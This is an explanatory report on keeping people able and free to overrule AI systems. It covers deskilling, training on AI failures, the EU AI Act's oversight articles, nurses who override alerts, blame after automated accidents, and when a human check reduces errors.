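People have handed many skills over to machines without much harm. In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation" and compare AI to calculators and autopilots. An endoscopist who trusts the AI to spot growths could put more effort into exposing every part of the bowel wall and deciding what to do about each finding.

Patients can benefit from AI overall even if deskilling is real. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If we take that gain and the 6-point loss in Poland at face value, and the AI is unavailable for 1% of 10,000 colonoscopies, doctors would find adenomas in about 800 more patients because of the AI and miss them in six because of lost skill. The AI would have to be unavailable for more than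 half of colonoscopies before the additional misses outnumbered the additional detections.

Both figures are uncertain. Many observational studies found no gain from AI, as Budzyń and colleagues note in their reply, and without a gain, nothing offsets the loss. The argument also assumes that people use their freed attention well. One purpose of cockpit automation was to give pilots more time to follow the flight. But in Casner and colleagues' simulator, pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the automation on, and 7% when flying by hand without a flight director.

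Van de Sande and colleagues accept that giving up a skill becomes unsafe if people still need it when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". This suggests judging each skill by whether the operator would need it when the AI fails.

How much operators need to be able to work without the AI depends on how it fails. If it stops working, pilots need this ability more than endoscopists do, because an endoscopist can often postpone a routine examination until the AI is back, but a pilot cannot postpone a landing. If the AI keeps running but is wrong, operators don't know they have a reason to postpone unless they can spot the error themselves. The endoscopist then needs to be able to search the bowel wall independently, and the nurse needs to be able to read a heart-rate trend that contradicts the AI's low-risk rating.

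The test separates two programming skills that used to go together, remembering syntax and debugging. Programmers can probably forget the exact syntax of a command safely, since they can look it up, which is partly why Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz. But they need to keep their debugging skill to find out why AI-written code has gone wrong. Similarly, someone who uses a calculator can forget how to do long division but should still be able to tell that an answer is a hundred times too big.

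The test works only for failures that someone can foresee, and resilience engineering starts from the assumption that some failures will be surprises. It therefore makes sense to keep general skills, such as working out what a system is doing, longer than the steps of a particular procedure. Not everyone has to keep every skill. A hospital could let most of its nurses get out of practice at reading trends if a colleague who is still good at it can reach the bedside in time, but a nurse alone on the night shift would need the skill.

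## Can training and practice keep operators ready?

Employers can train operators to do the work by hand, notice when an AI system is wrong, use it more safely, or respond to a failure as a team. Getting better at one of these skills does little to improve the others. In the few relevant experiments, practice with real failures helped people notice similar failures, while lessons about the limits of the machine or of their own ability helped much less.

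### Hand flying after Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected. The readings came back within about a minute, but by then the pilot at the controls had raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but this pilot mostly kept pulling it up, even though a stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

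French investigators found that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed there. Airline stall training at the time usually ended at the first warning. Pilots practised at low altitude, where they added power and tried to lose as little height as possible.

Regulators have since changed how pilots are trained to handle stalls. Pilots now learn to lower the nose first, even if the aircraft loses height, and they practise full stalls and other upsets in a simulator. A US rule of 2013 gave airlines until 2019 to introduce this training, partly because many simulators could not reproduce a full stall realistically. The rule was at least as much a response to another 2009 crash, near Buffalo, in which a Colgan Air captain also pulled back on the controls as the aircraft stalled. In January 2013 the FAA also urged airlines to let pilots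 fly by hand more often, on ordinary flights as well as in training.

Nobody can say with much confidence how many accidents this training has prevented, because airliners rarely stall and because aircraft and procedures changed over the same years. A 2013 study also gives reason to doubt that simulator sessions prepare pilots for real emergencies. Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a simulator. The pilots responded well when the events came the way they do in training, but less appropriately and much less consistently when the same events came unexpectedly. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall practises recovering from a stall but not recognising one, and the Air France crew never seem to have recognised theirs.

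### Practising on failures

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) that letting people see an automated aid fail is much more effective than telling them it can fail. They taught engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

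The students then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid reported the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned about as much from one real miss as the second had from training, but on a hospital ward a miss like that could harm a patient.

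The benefit was narrow, however. For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who had practised on missed alarms watched the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm, but they checked its diagnoses no more carefully than the others. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did no extra checking when the aid gave no alarm. By the same logic, practice with a dashboard's false alarms would not prepare a nurse to catch a patient wrongly marked low-risk.

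Only 23 students completed this experiment, and they took the test on the same day as the training. About a fifth of those who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong, so more checking would not have fixed their mistake.

A tutorial that included wrong AI advice had a more disappointing result. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), people answered logic questions, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. Between two sets of six questions, some participants took a four-question tutorial meant mainly to correct people's inflated views of their own reasoning. Half of the advice in the tutorial was misleading. If participants answered wrongly, the tutorial showed them the right answer and explained why theirs was wrong.

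As one test of the resilience measure described earlier, Liu re-analysed the data from 249 participants. Among tutorial participants who had misjudged how well they were doing, the average self-assessment error fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But the tutorial did not measurably help people reach the right answer when the AI misled them. The estimated effect was a loss of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 8.9 to a gain of 6.0, so a modest benefit is still possible.

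The two experiments differ in what participants could check when they became suspicious. The engineering students could check the aid against tank levels and flow rates, while people answering logic questions could only reread the same paragraph. If this difference explains the results, failure training should work best where operators have separate evidence, and it should teach them to use that evidence at the right moment.

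### Answering before the AI does

Software can also push people into better habits, for example by making them commit to an answer before it shows them the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 199 online participants. Each had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time.

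Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others answered first and could then revise, had to click a button to see the advice, or waited 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these last three designs "cognitive forcing functions" and found no significant differences between them, so the main results combine all three. Those results don't show that answering first works better than a delay.

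When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice right away named the right ingredient in 8% of their answers. Forcing raised this to 27%, still well below the 49% among people who had no AI. It also reduced how often people followed the AI to the wrong ingredient, from 64% to 48%.

Over all questions, forcing made no significant difference: people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since they did much better on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse on the rest, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. At those rates, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. It could still be worthwhile below that rate if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than missing a right one. The estimate is rough, but it suggests reserving forcing for decisions where a wrong answer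 is dangerous.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to handle wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Employers may therefore have trouble keeping such features switched on. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking gave fully correct answers more often with these designs, while others got better at finding the ingredient but not significantly better at the whole task.

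A more recent trial with doctors found no overall advantage in answering first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 US doctors to diagnose written cases either before or after seeing a customised GPT-4's analysis. Doctors who answered first scored 75% with ordinary reference sources and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, which was not significantly higher, but they did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took about a minute longer per case.

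The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good idea. The trial was therefore a poor test of whether answering first protects doctors from bad advice. It did reveal a practical problem with the method, because doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system before it produced its own. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor may mistake such a list for confirmation. Software could avoid this by generating the AI's answer before receiving the doctor's, and hiding it until the doctor has finished.

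Forming an opinion before using AI doesn't make people good at deciding when to abandon that opinion, either. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* compared the accuracy of 185 medical students before and after they used AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and got worse for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did.

### Drills and days without AI

Most of this research concerns one person at a screen, but containing a failure usually takes several people. Software companies rehearse that part deliberately. Google has held company-wide disaster exercises since 2006, and Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its own servers at random during working hours. A planned drill usually goes like this:

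1. The organisers choose a failure, such as losing a database, and write down what they expect to happen.
2. They set a limit on the damage and name someone who can stop the exercise.
3. They cause the failure at a time when experts are at work, without telling the responders what it is.
4. The responders diagnose and repair it with their normal tools while an observer notes what they tried, whom they called and how long it took.
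5. Everyone compares the result with the prediction, fixes what didn't work and later runs the drill again.

Teams can also do this as a conversation. One engineer describes the symptoms of a past outage, a colleague says what they would check, and the first engineer tells them what that check would show.

Most of the evidence that drills help teams respond better comes from companies' own accounts. But a drill can be worth running even if nobody's skill improves, because it tests the backup. At the hospital where the drug cabinet froze, one rehearsal would have shown that staff could not use the bypass without knowing which drawer held each drug.

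A hospital could adapt the method to its risk dashboard by replaying old cases on a training copy. In one drill the dashboard would go blank, and in another it would keep running but mark a deteriorating patient as low risk. The second drill matters more for silent failures. Responders shouldn't know beforehand which drill they are getting. The second drill should continue after somebody notices the error, since the team still has to find out who can switch the dashboard off and which other patients to recheck.

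Scheduled work without AI is simpler. A manager picks a shift with enough staff, switches the AI off and has them do the whole task themselves. Someone records how long the work takes and how good it is, then compares this with earlier sessions. If the AI processes the same cases afterwards, staff can also see what they and the AI each missed. On a busy ward, using past records would be safer than practising on patients who need the AI's help.

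Days without AI may not be enough to preserve performance. The Polish endoscopists whose detection rate fell had such days, because their AI was switched on and off by date. If AI caused the fall, it did so despite regular unaided work. However, those days were ordinary clinics that weren't designed as practice with feedback. They also prepared the doctors only to work without AI, not to catch its errors.

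### What employers have to teach

Employers usually offer something much shorter, such as an online course on what AI can do and where it makes mistakes. Even a long course may leave people vulnerable to flawed advice. The doctors in the Pakistani trial described earlier had 20 hours of AI training, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, though Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that experiencing failures can reduce some of the errors.

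European law now requires little more than such a course. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Organisations must consider their staff's knowledge and the setting in which they use the AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

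The European Commission proposed dropping the duty for employers, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in the weaker form, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The new regulation states that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller ones. That is reasonable for a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but the article applies equally to a hospital, and it does not require staff to practise on failures or show that they can catch one.

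A stronger rule in the Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The same regulation postponed this requirement to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Guidance for a particular machine can be more demanding. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* gives sample requirements for an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care. They include educating clinicians about the AI's limits and giving them enough training and exposure to maintain their core skills, so that they can take over when the pump fails. The Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply with Article 4, and could include training of this kind.

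### Between sessions and beyond the script

Skills fade between training sessions, and some fade quickly. In a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, trainees' memory for procedures weakened after four months without flying. An operator who trains once a year could spend much of the year out of practice. There is also little research on how long people stay alert after seeing an AI fail.

Airport screeners practise during ordinary work. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and afterwards tells the screener whether they caught the fake. A hospital could train staff with planted errors in a similar way, but this would take attention from real cases. If staff saw ten planted errors for every real one, they might start to assume that anything odd was a test.

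More frequent practice doesn't prepare operators for failures that nobody has thought to rehearse. In Bahner and colleagues' study, students who had practised on an aid's missed alarms were unprepared when the same aid, on the same screen, gave a wrong diagnosis. Trainers can vary the failures, but they can only include ones they can imagine, and an update to the AI may introduce others.

A rehearsed response sometimes works for an unfamiliar failure, if somebody recognises that it applies. The Lion Air crew that landed safely had never heard of MCAS, but with a third pilot's help they realised they could use an existing procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself. The next day's crew did not realise this in time.

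## Who may overrule an AI system, and what happens to those who do?

An operator who has spotted an error also needs to be free to act on it. Formal permission to overrule an AI system can come from a law, a job description or a button on the screen. Practical freedom is harder to provide, because the operator needs enough time to act, protection from discipline, and a manager who will back the decision.

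Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse who had little authority to overrule an AI system. Adam Hart, a nurse with 14 years' experience at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working properly, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

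The AI system had only flagged a risk. The protocol turned the flag into an order, so Hart had to defy a colleague as well as reject the system's warning. The dispute ended well because a doctor happened to be within earshot. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems in two articles. Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that supply these systems, and Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use them. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants or emergency patients, and many of those in medical devices.

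Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
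- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

The article specifies how many people must check a system's output for only one use, which is identifying someone remotely, for example from a camera. Two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control.

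The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. If a deployer has reason to think a system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the regulator. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

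The words "authority" and "support" are the closest the two articles come to addressing an operator's practical freedom to overrule a system. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum staffing or time per decision, so a nurse could have full authority to reject a risk score but only 30 seconds to decide. The duty to stop using a dangerous system falls on the hospital, and neither article prevents a hospital from disciplining a nurse for an override. EU whistleblower protection covers people who report breaches of the Act, but a nurse who rejects a score isn't reporting a breach.

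*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce. Awareness may not help much anyway, since most of the engineering students whom Bahner and colleagues had only warned about a faulty aid still missed its first failure.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026 for most stand-alone systems. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, but the law itself changed only with the European Union regulation that also weakened the AI literacy duty. It came into force six days before the old deadline. The dates are now:

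| Type of high-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring or emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only if their design later changes significantly |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
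| AI in cars, aircraft and machinery | Not directly, because separate product laws cover them |

The rule for older systems could matter more than the delay. A private clinic that installs a triage system in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to follow Article 26 for that system. The Commission can limit Article 14 for medical devices and some other products if product law already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify where. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital would keep its duties towards its oversight staff even if the Commission reduced the manufacturer's duties.

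### Independent judgement by law

Several US states have passed laws on how health insurers use AI. Utah's SB 319, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers requests for insurers to approve treatment in advance. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a health professional who turns down a request must use independent medical judgement, "separate from and not dictated by AI recommendations". Insurers must also tell the state, healthcare providers and patients whether they use AI in these reviews.

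Utah's law not only permits reviewers to think independently but requires it. They still need time to do so. A reviewer with one minute per request can hardly read the patient's records and will probably agree with the AI whatever the law requires. An employer could also discourage independence without forbidding it, for example by asking reviewers to explain each time they depart from the AI's recommendation.

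### Nurses who disagree

Some nurses have told reporters that they feel this kind of pressure. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American about a chest sensor that sent vague alerts about changes in patients' vital signs. Beebe invoked the union's contract to demand a discussion before the hospital introduced the sensor, and felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the sensor after piloting it for about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

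Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, estimated that half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with its care teams. Both statements can be true, since a nurse may be free to reject an alert but still have to check it first.

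These accounts are good evidence of how a workplace can discourage overrides, but they can't establish how often it happens. The article describes friction with colleagues and managers, not dismissals or formal discipline.

National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, wants protection for nurses who override AI, and had held more than 20 demonstrations by March 2025, according to OR Manager (2025). In a survey the union ran in 2024, most nurses whose hospitals used software to rate the severity of patients' illnesses said its ratings differed from their own. Nurses with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so it may overstate how common these disagreements are. It also doesn't show whether the nurses or the software were right.

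For *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (2026), Jiang, Kong and colleagues invited all 196 eligible triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals piloting the same AI system to take a survey, and analysed 162 responses. The system recommended an urgency level for each patient, and the nurse made the final decision. The survey asked about psychological safety, meaning a nurse's belief that they can use, question or report concerns about the AI's recommendations without blame or punishment.

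In a survey by Jiang and colleagues, nurses who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety tended to score 0.40 standard deviations higher on attitude toward the AI system, after allowing for how well it fitted their work and how explainable it was. This gives hospitals some reason to think that protecting nurses who challenge an AI system won't turn those nurses against it. However, the researchers surveyed the nurses only once, so liking the system may have made them feel safer, rather than the reverse. The survey also measured willingness to use the AI and did not track what happened to nurses who overrode it.

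Research on nursing and AI includes few direct observations. Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, found only three primary studies among the 14 publications that met their criteria. They recommend that hospitals set up escalation pathways so that a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation knows whom to call. A hospital that recorded those calls would begin to learn how often nurses disagree, who turns out to be right and how managers respond.

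### Why hospitals want limits on overrides

Hospitals have reasons to restrict overrides. A nurse who wrongly rejects a sepsis alert may delay treatment, and early treatment is critical. Protocols also protect patients from mistakes by tired, inexperienced or overconfident staff. The California Hospital Association and groups representing doctors, insurers and others objected in a joint letter to giving health workers "unrestrained authority to override" an AI output without review or supervision.

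The letter also said that clinicians already "retain full oversight and responsibility". These positions are compatible only if a nurse who disagrees with the system can reach a supervisor quickly, because otherwise the nurse is responsible but has no authority to overrule it.

The letter opposed AB 2575, a California bill that the legislature passed in August 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), employers could not have punished a worker giving direct patient care "based solely on" overriding an AI recommendation or relying on one. Workers would still have had to meet professional standards and follow their employer's procedures, except any that required them to defer to the AI. Careless overrides would therefore have had no special protection, which partly answers the hospitals' objection. Because of the word "solely", a hospital could also have claimed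 that it had disciplined a nurse for something else.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pressed for that year and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. A US Senate bill, described in Congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act*, would protect clinicians nationwide from being penalized at work for overriding or challenging AI.

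AB 2575 would also have barred a company that built or deployed a clinical AI system from escaping liability in a lawsuit by arguing that a health worker should have overridden the system. The company could still have presented evidence that other people shared the fault.

### The moral crumple zone

That part of the bill addressed a problem that Elish (2019) named in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over the automated system, and this protects the technology's reputation. Elish argues that this can happen by accident or by design.

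One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and operators relied on a reading that wrongly suggested there was plenty. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

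Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident. But designers had built the misleading control room, and managers had tolerated weeks of trouble with a clogging filter. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found such problems throughout the system, yet it also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". The commission thereby treated the control room's design as if it were separate from the operators' mistakes.

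### The Uber crash

Elish opens the paper with a newer case. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

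The case for holding the driver responsible is serious. The driver's only job was to watch the road, and Uber banned drivers from using their phones. NTSB investigators found that Vasquez had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip while a television programme streamed on a phone, and they named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash. (Vasquez later said the programme was only on in the background.) The investigators also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Using the car's ordinary brake pedal or steering wheel would have overridden the software at once.

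Uber had also made the driver's attention the last protection. It had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and its own software delayed braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It sounded an alert only about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. The NTSB listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and lack of protection against their complacency as contributing causes.

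Vasquez therefore fits only part of Elish's definition. Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because the danger was visible through the windscreen and the controls worked. A driver who kept watching could have made up for the late alert. But a person can be at fault and still absorb blame that belongs partly to others. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges, though Uber settled with Herzberg's family, stopped testing in Arizona and later sold its self-driving business.

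Convicting the driver may deter other safety drivers from looking at their phones, but it gives a company little reason to put a second person back in the car.

### How mock jurors judge disagreement

Blame can also influence operators before anything goes wrong. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 people acting as jurors. They read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan that an AI system had correctly flagged as abnormal. The patient suffered permanent brain damage. The radiologist read the scan only after the AI flagged it in one version, and both before and after seeing the AI's result in the other.

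Nearly 75% of those who read that the radiologist looked once decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those who read about two looks.

The radiologist disagreed with the AI in both versions. In an earlier experiment with the same case, the team compared disagreement with agreement and found that mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the bleed. Jurors were also more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates.

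The jurors' reasoning is understandable, because someone who dismisses a correct warning has ignored evidence that others did not have. But only cases that end in harm reach court. Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans, of which 20 show a real bleed. A radiologist dismisses 70 of the 80 false alarms and one real bleed. Of those 71 dismissals, only the missed bleed might reach court, even though the other 70 spared patients needless tests.

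The safest course for the radiologist is to order more tests whenever the AI flags something. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that the consequences of disagreeing with the AI are so serious that radiologists have an incentive not to, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary follow-up as a result. When the AI instead wrongly passes a scan as normal, a radiologist who suspects a bleed risks little by ordering another test. But one who goes along with the AI can expect more sympathy if the bleed turns up later, which weakens the incentive to search hard for the AI's mistakes.

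Real cases may turn out differently, because jurors in a trial hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. But the incentive depends on what radiologists expect to happen, and a radiologist who reads about these results might well become more cautious about disagreeing with the AI.

### The pilot in command and the assembly line

Aviation and car manufacturing have each given frontline workers real authority to intervene, in very different ways.

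US aviation rules give the pilot in command final authority over the operation of the aircraft and direct responsibility for it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, and has to explain this in writing only if the FAA asks. This suits a job in which the crew may have seconds to act and nobody on the ground can take over. The FAA will also usually not penalise pilots for an unintentional violation if they promptly report it to a confidential system run by NASA.

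The weakness of this model is that the pilot stays responsible even when the machine takes away the means of control. The captain of the Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in 2018 had full legal authority over the aircraft, but nobody had told the crew about MCAS, the software that was pushing the nose down.

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord. A team leader comes to help, and if the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station, the line stops. The worker can pull the cord on a suspicion, without knowing the cause or having to decide alone what to do next. The company accepts some unnecessary stops in order to catch defects early. This works only if managers treat a mistaken pull as normal, because workers who are reprimanded for one will hesitate to pull the cord again.

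A pilot can make the final decision, while an assembly worker can only pause the work and get a second opinion. Hart needed the assembly worker's kind of authority. If nurses had had the right to hold an AI-prompted treatment until a doctor had looked at the patient, the result would have been the same without relying on a doctor to overhear. Such a right would also answer much of the California hospitals' objection, because each use of it would bring in a supervisor. Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, adapted Toyota's method in 2002 so that any employee could halt care that seemed unsafe and call in managers to investigate.

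A patient with sepsis gets worse while waiting, unlike a car on a stopped production line. A hospital that gave nurses the right to put treatment on hold would therefore need a time limit for the doctor's response and somebody free to meet it. Toyota keeps team leaders close to the line so that they can respond quickly. On an understaffed ward at night, a nurse could put treatment on hold and then find that nobody was available.

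## When does a human check make outcomes worse?

Protecting operators who overrule an AI system makes sense only if their overrides do more good than harm. An operator who checks the system's work corrects some of its errors but also rejects some outputs that were right. If the mistaken rejections outnumber the corrections, checking increases the total number of errors.

### The break-even point

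Suppose an AI system gets a share e of its outputs wrong. An operator checks all of them, catches and corrects a share c of the errors, and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct outputs. The errors that remain are the ones the operator missed, e(1 − c), plus the ones the operator introduced, (1 − e)f:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without a check the error rate is e, so checking lowers it only if

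ec > (1 − e)f

Take an operator who catches 60% of errors and overrides only 1% of correct outputs, and who has 10,000 outputs to check.

| | AI wrong 2% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the check | 200 | 100 |
| Errors the operator misses | 80 | 40 |
| Correct outputs the operator spoils | 98 | 99 |
| Errors after the check | 178 (1.78%) | 139 (1.39%) |

The operator is equally careful in both columns, but the better system leaves fewer errors to catch and about as many correct outputs to spoil. The check breaks even when the AI's error rate is f/(c + f), or about 1.64% here. An operator who overrides at random rejects the same share of right and wrong outputs, so c equals f, and the check helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

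In practice, c and f depend on the AI system. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. If the operator in the example caught only 30% of errors, the break-even point would rise to 3.2%. But people also override a system less when they trust it. If f also fell to 0.2%, the break-even point would drop to about 0.7%, and the check would help slightly at an error rate of 1%.

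### When a missed error costs far more

The formula counts every mistake equally, even though some mistakes are often much more harmful than others. A patient may die if a nurse accepts an incorrect low-risk label, whereas doubting a correct one only means a few minutes spent checking on the patient.

Suppose a missed error does 50 times as much harm as a needless override. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, 10,000 unchecked outputs contain 100 errors, which do 5,000 units of harm. With the check, 40 missed errors and 99 needless overrides do 2,099 units. The check raises the number of mistakes from 100 to 139 but cuts the harm by more than half. At these rates, it reduces total harm if a missed error does more than about 1.65 times as much harm as a needless override.

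This leaves out the operator's time. The check saves about 2,900 units over 10,000 outputs, so it is worth doing only if each look costs less than 0.29 units. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes this cost in a rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. A person should review a field if

chance it is wrong > chance it is still wrong after review + (cost of review / cost of an error)

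If reviewing a field costs $5, an error costs $500 and reviewers leave 0.5% of fields wrong, review saves money only on fields with more than a 1.5% chance of being wrong. A company could send those fields to people and accept the rest, but it would need a reliable estimate of how likely each field is to be wrong. If it relies on the system's own confidence, wrong answers given with high confidence will skip review.

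### Are people and AI better together?

Most organisations don't know c or f for their own staff, but many experiments have compared people, AI and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

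The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (−0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

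Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an operator does when checking. They found a loss on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (−0.27) and a gain on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images (0.19), though the gain could be due to chance.

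*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappeared in the original team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so extraction errors could have affected the estimate.

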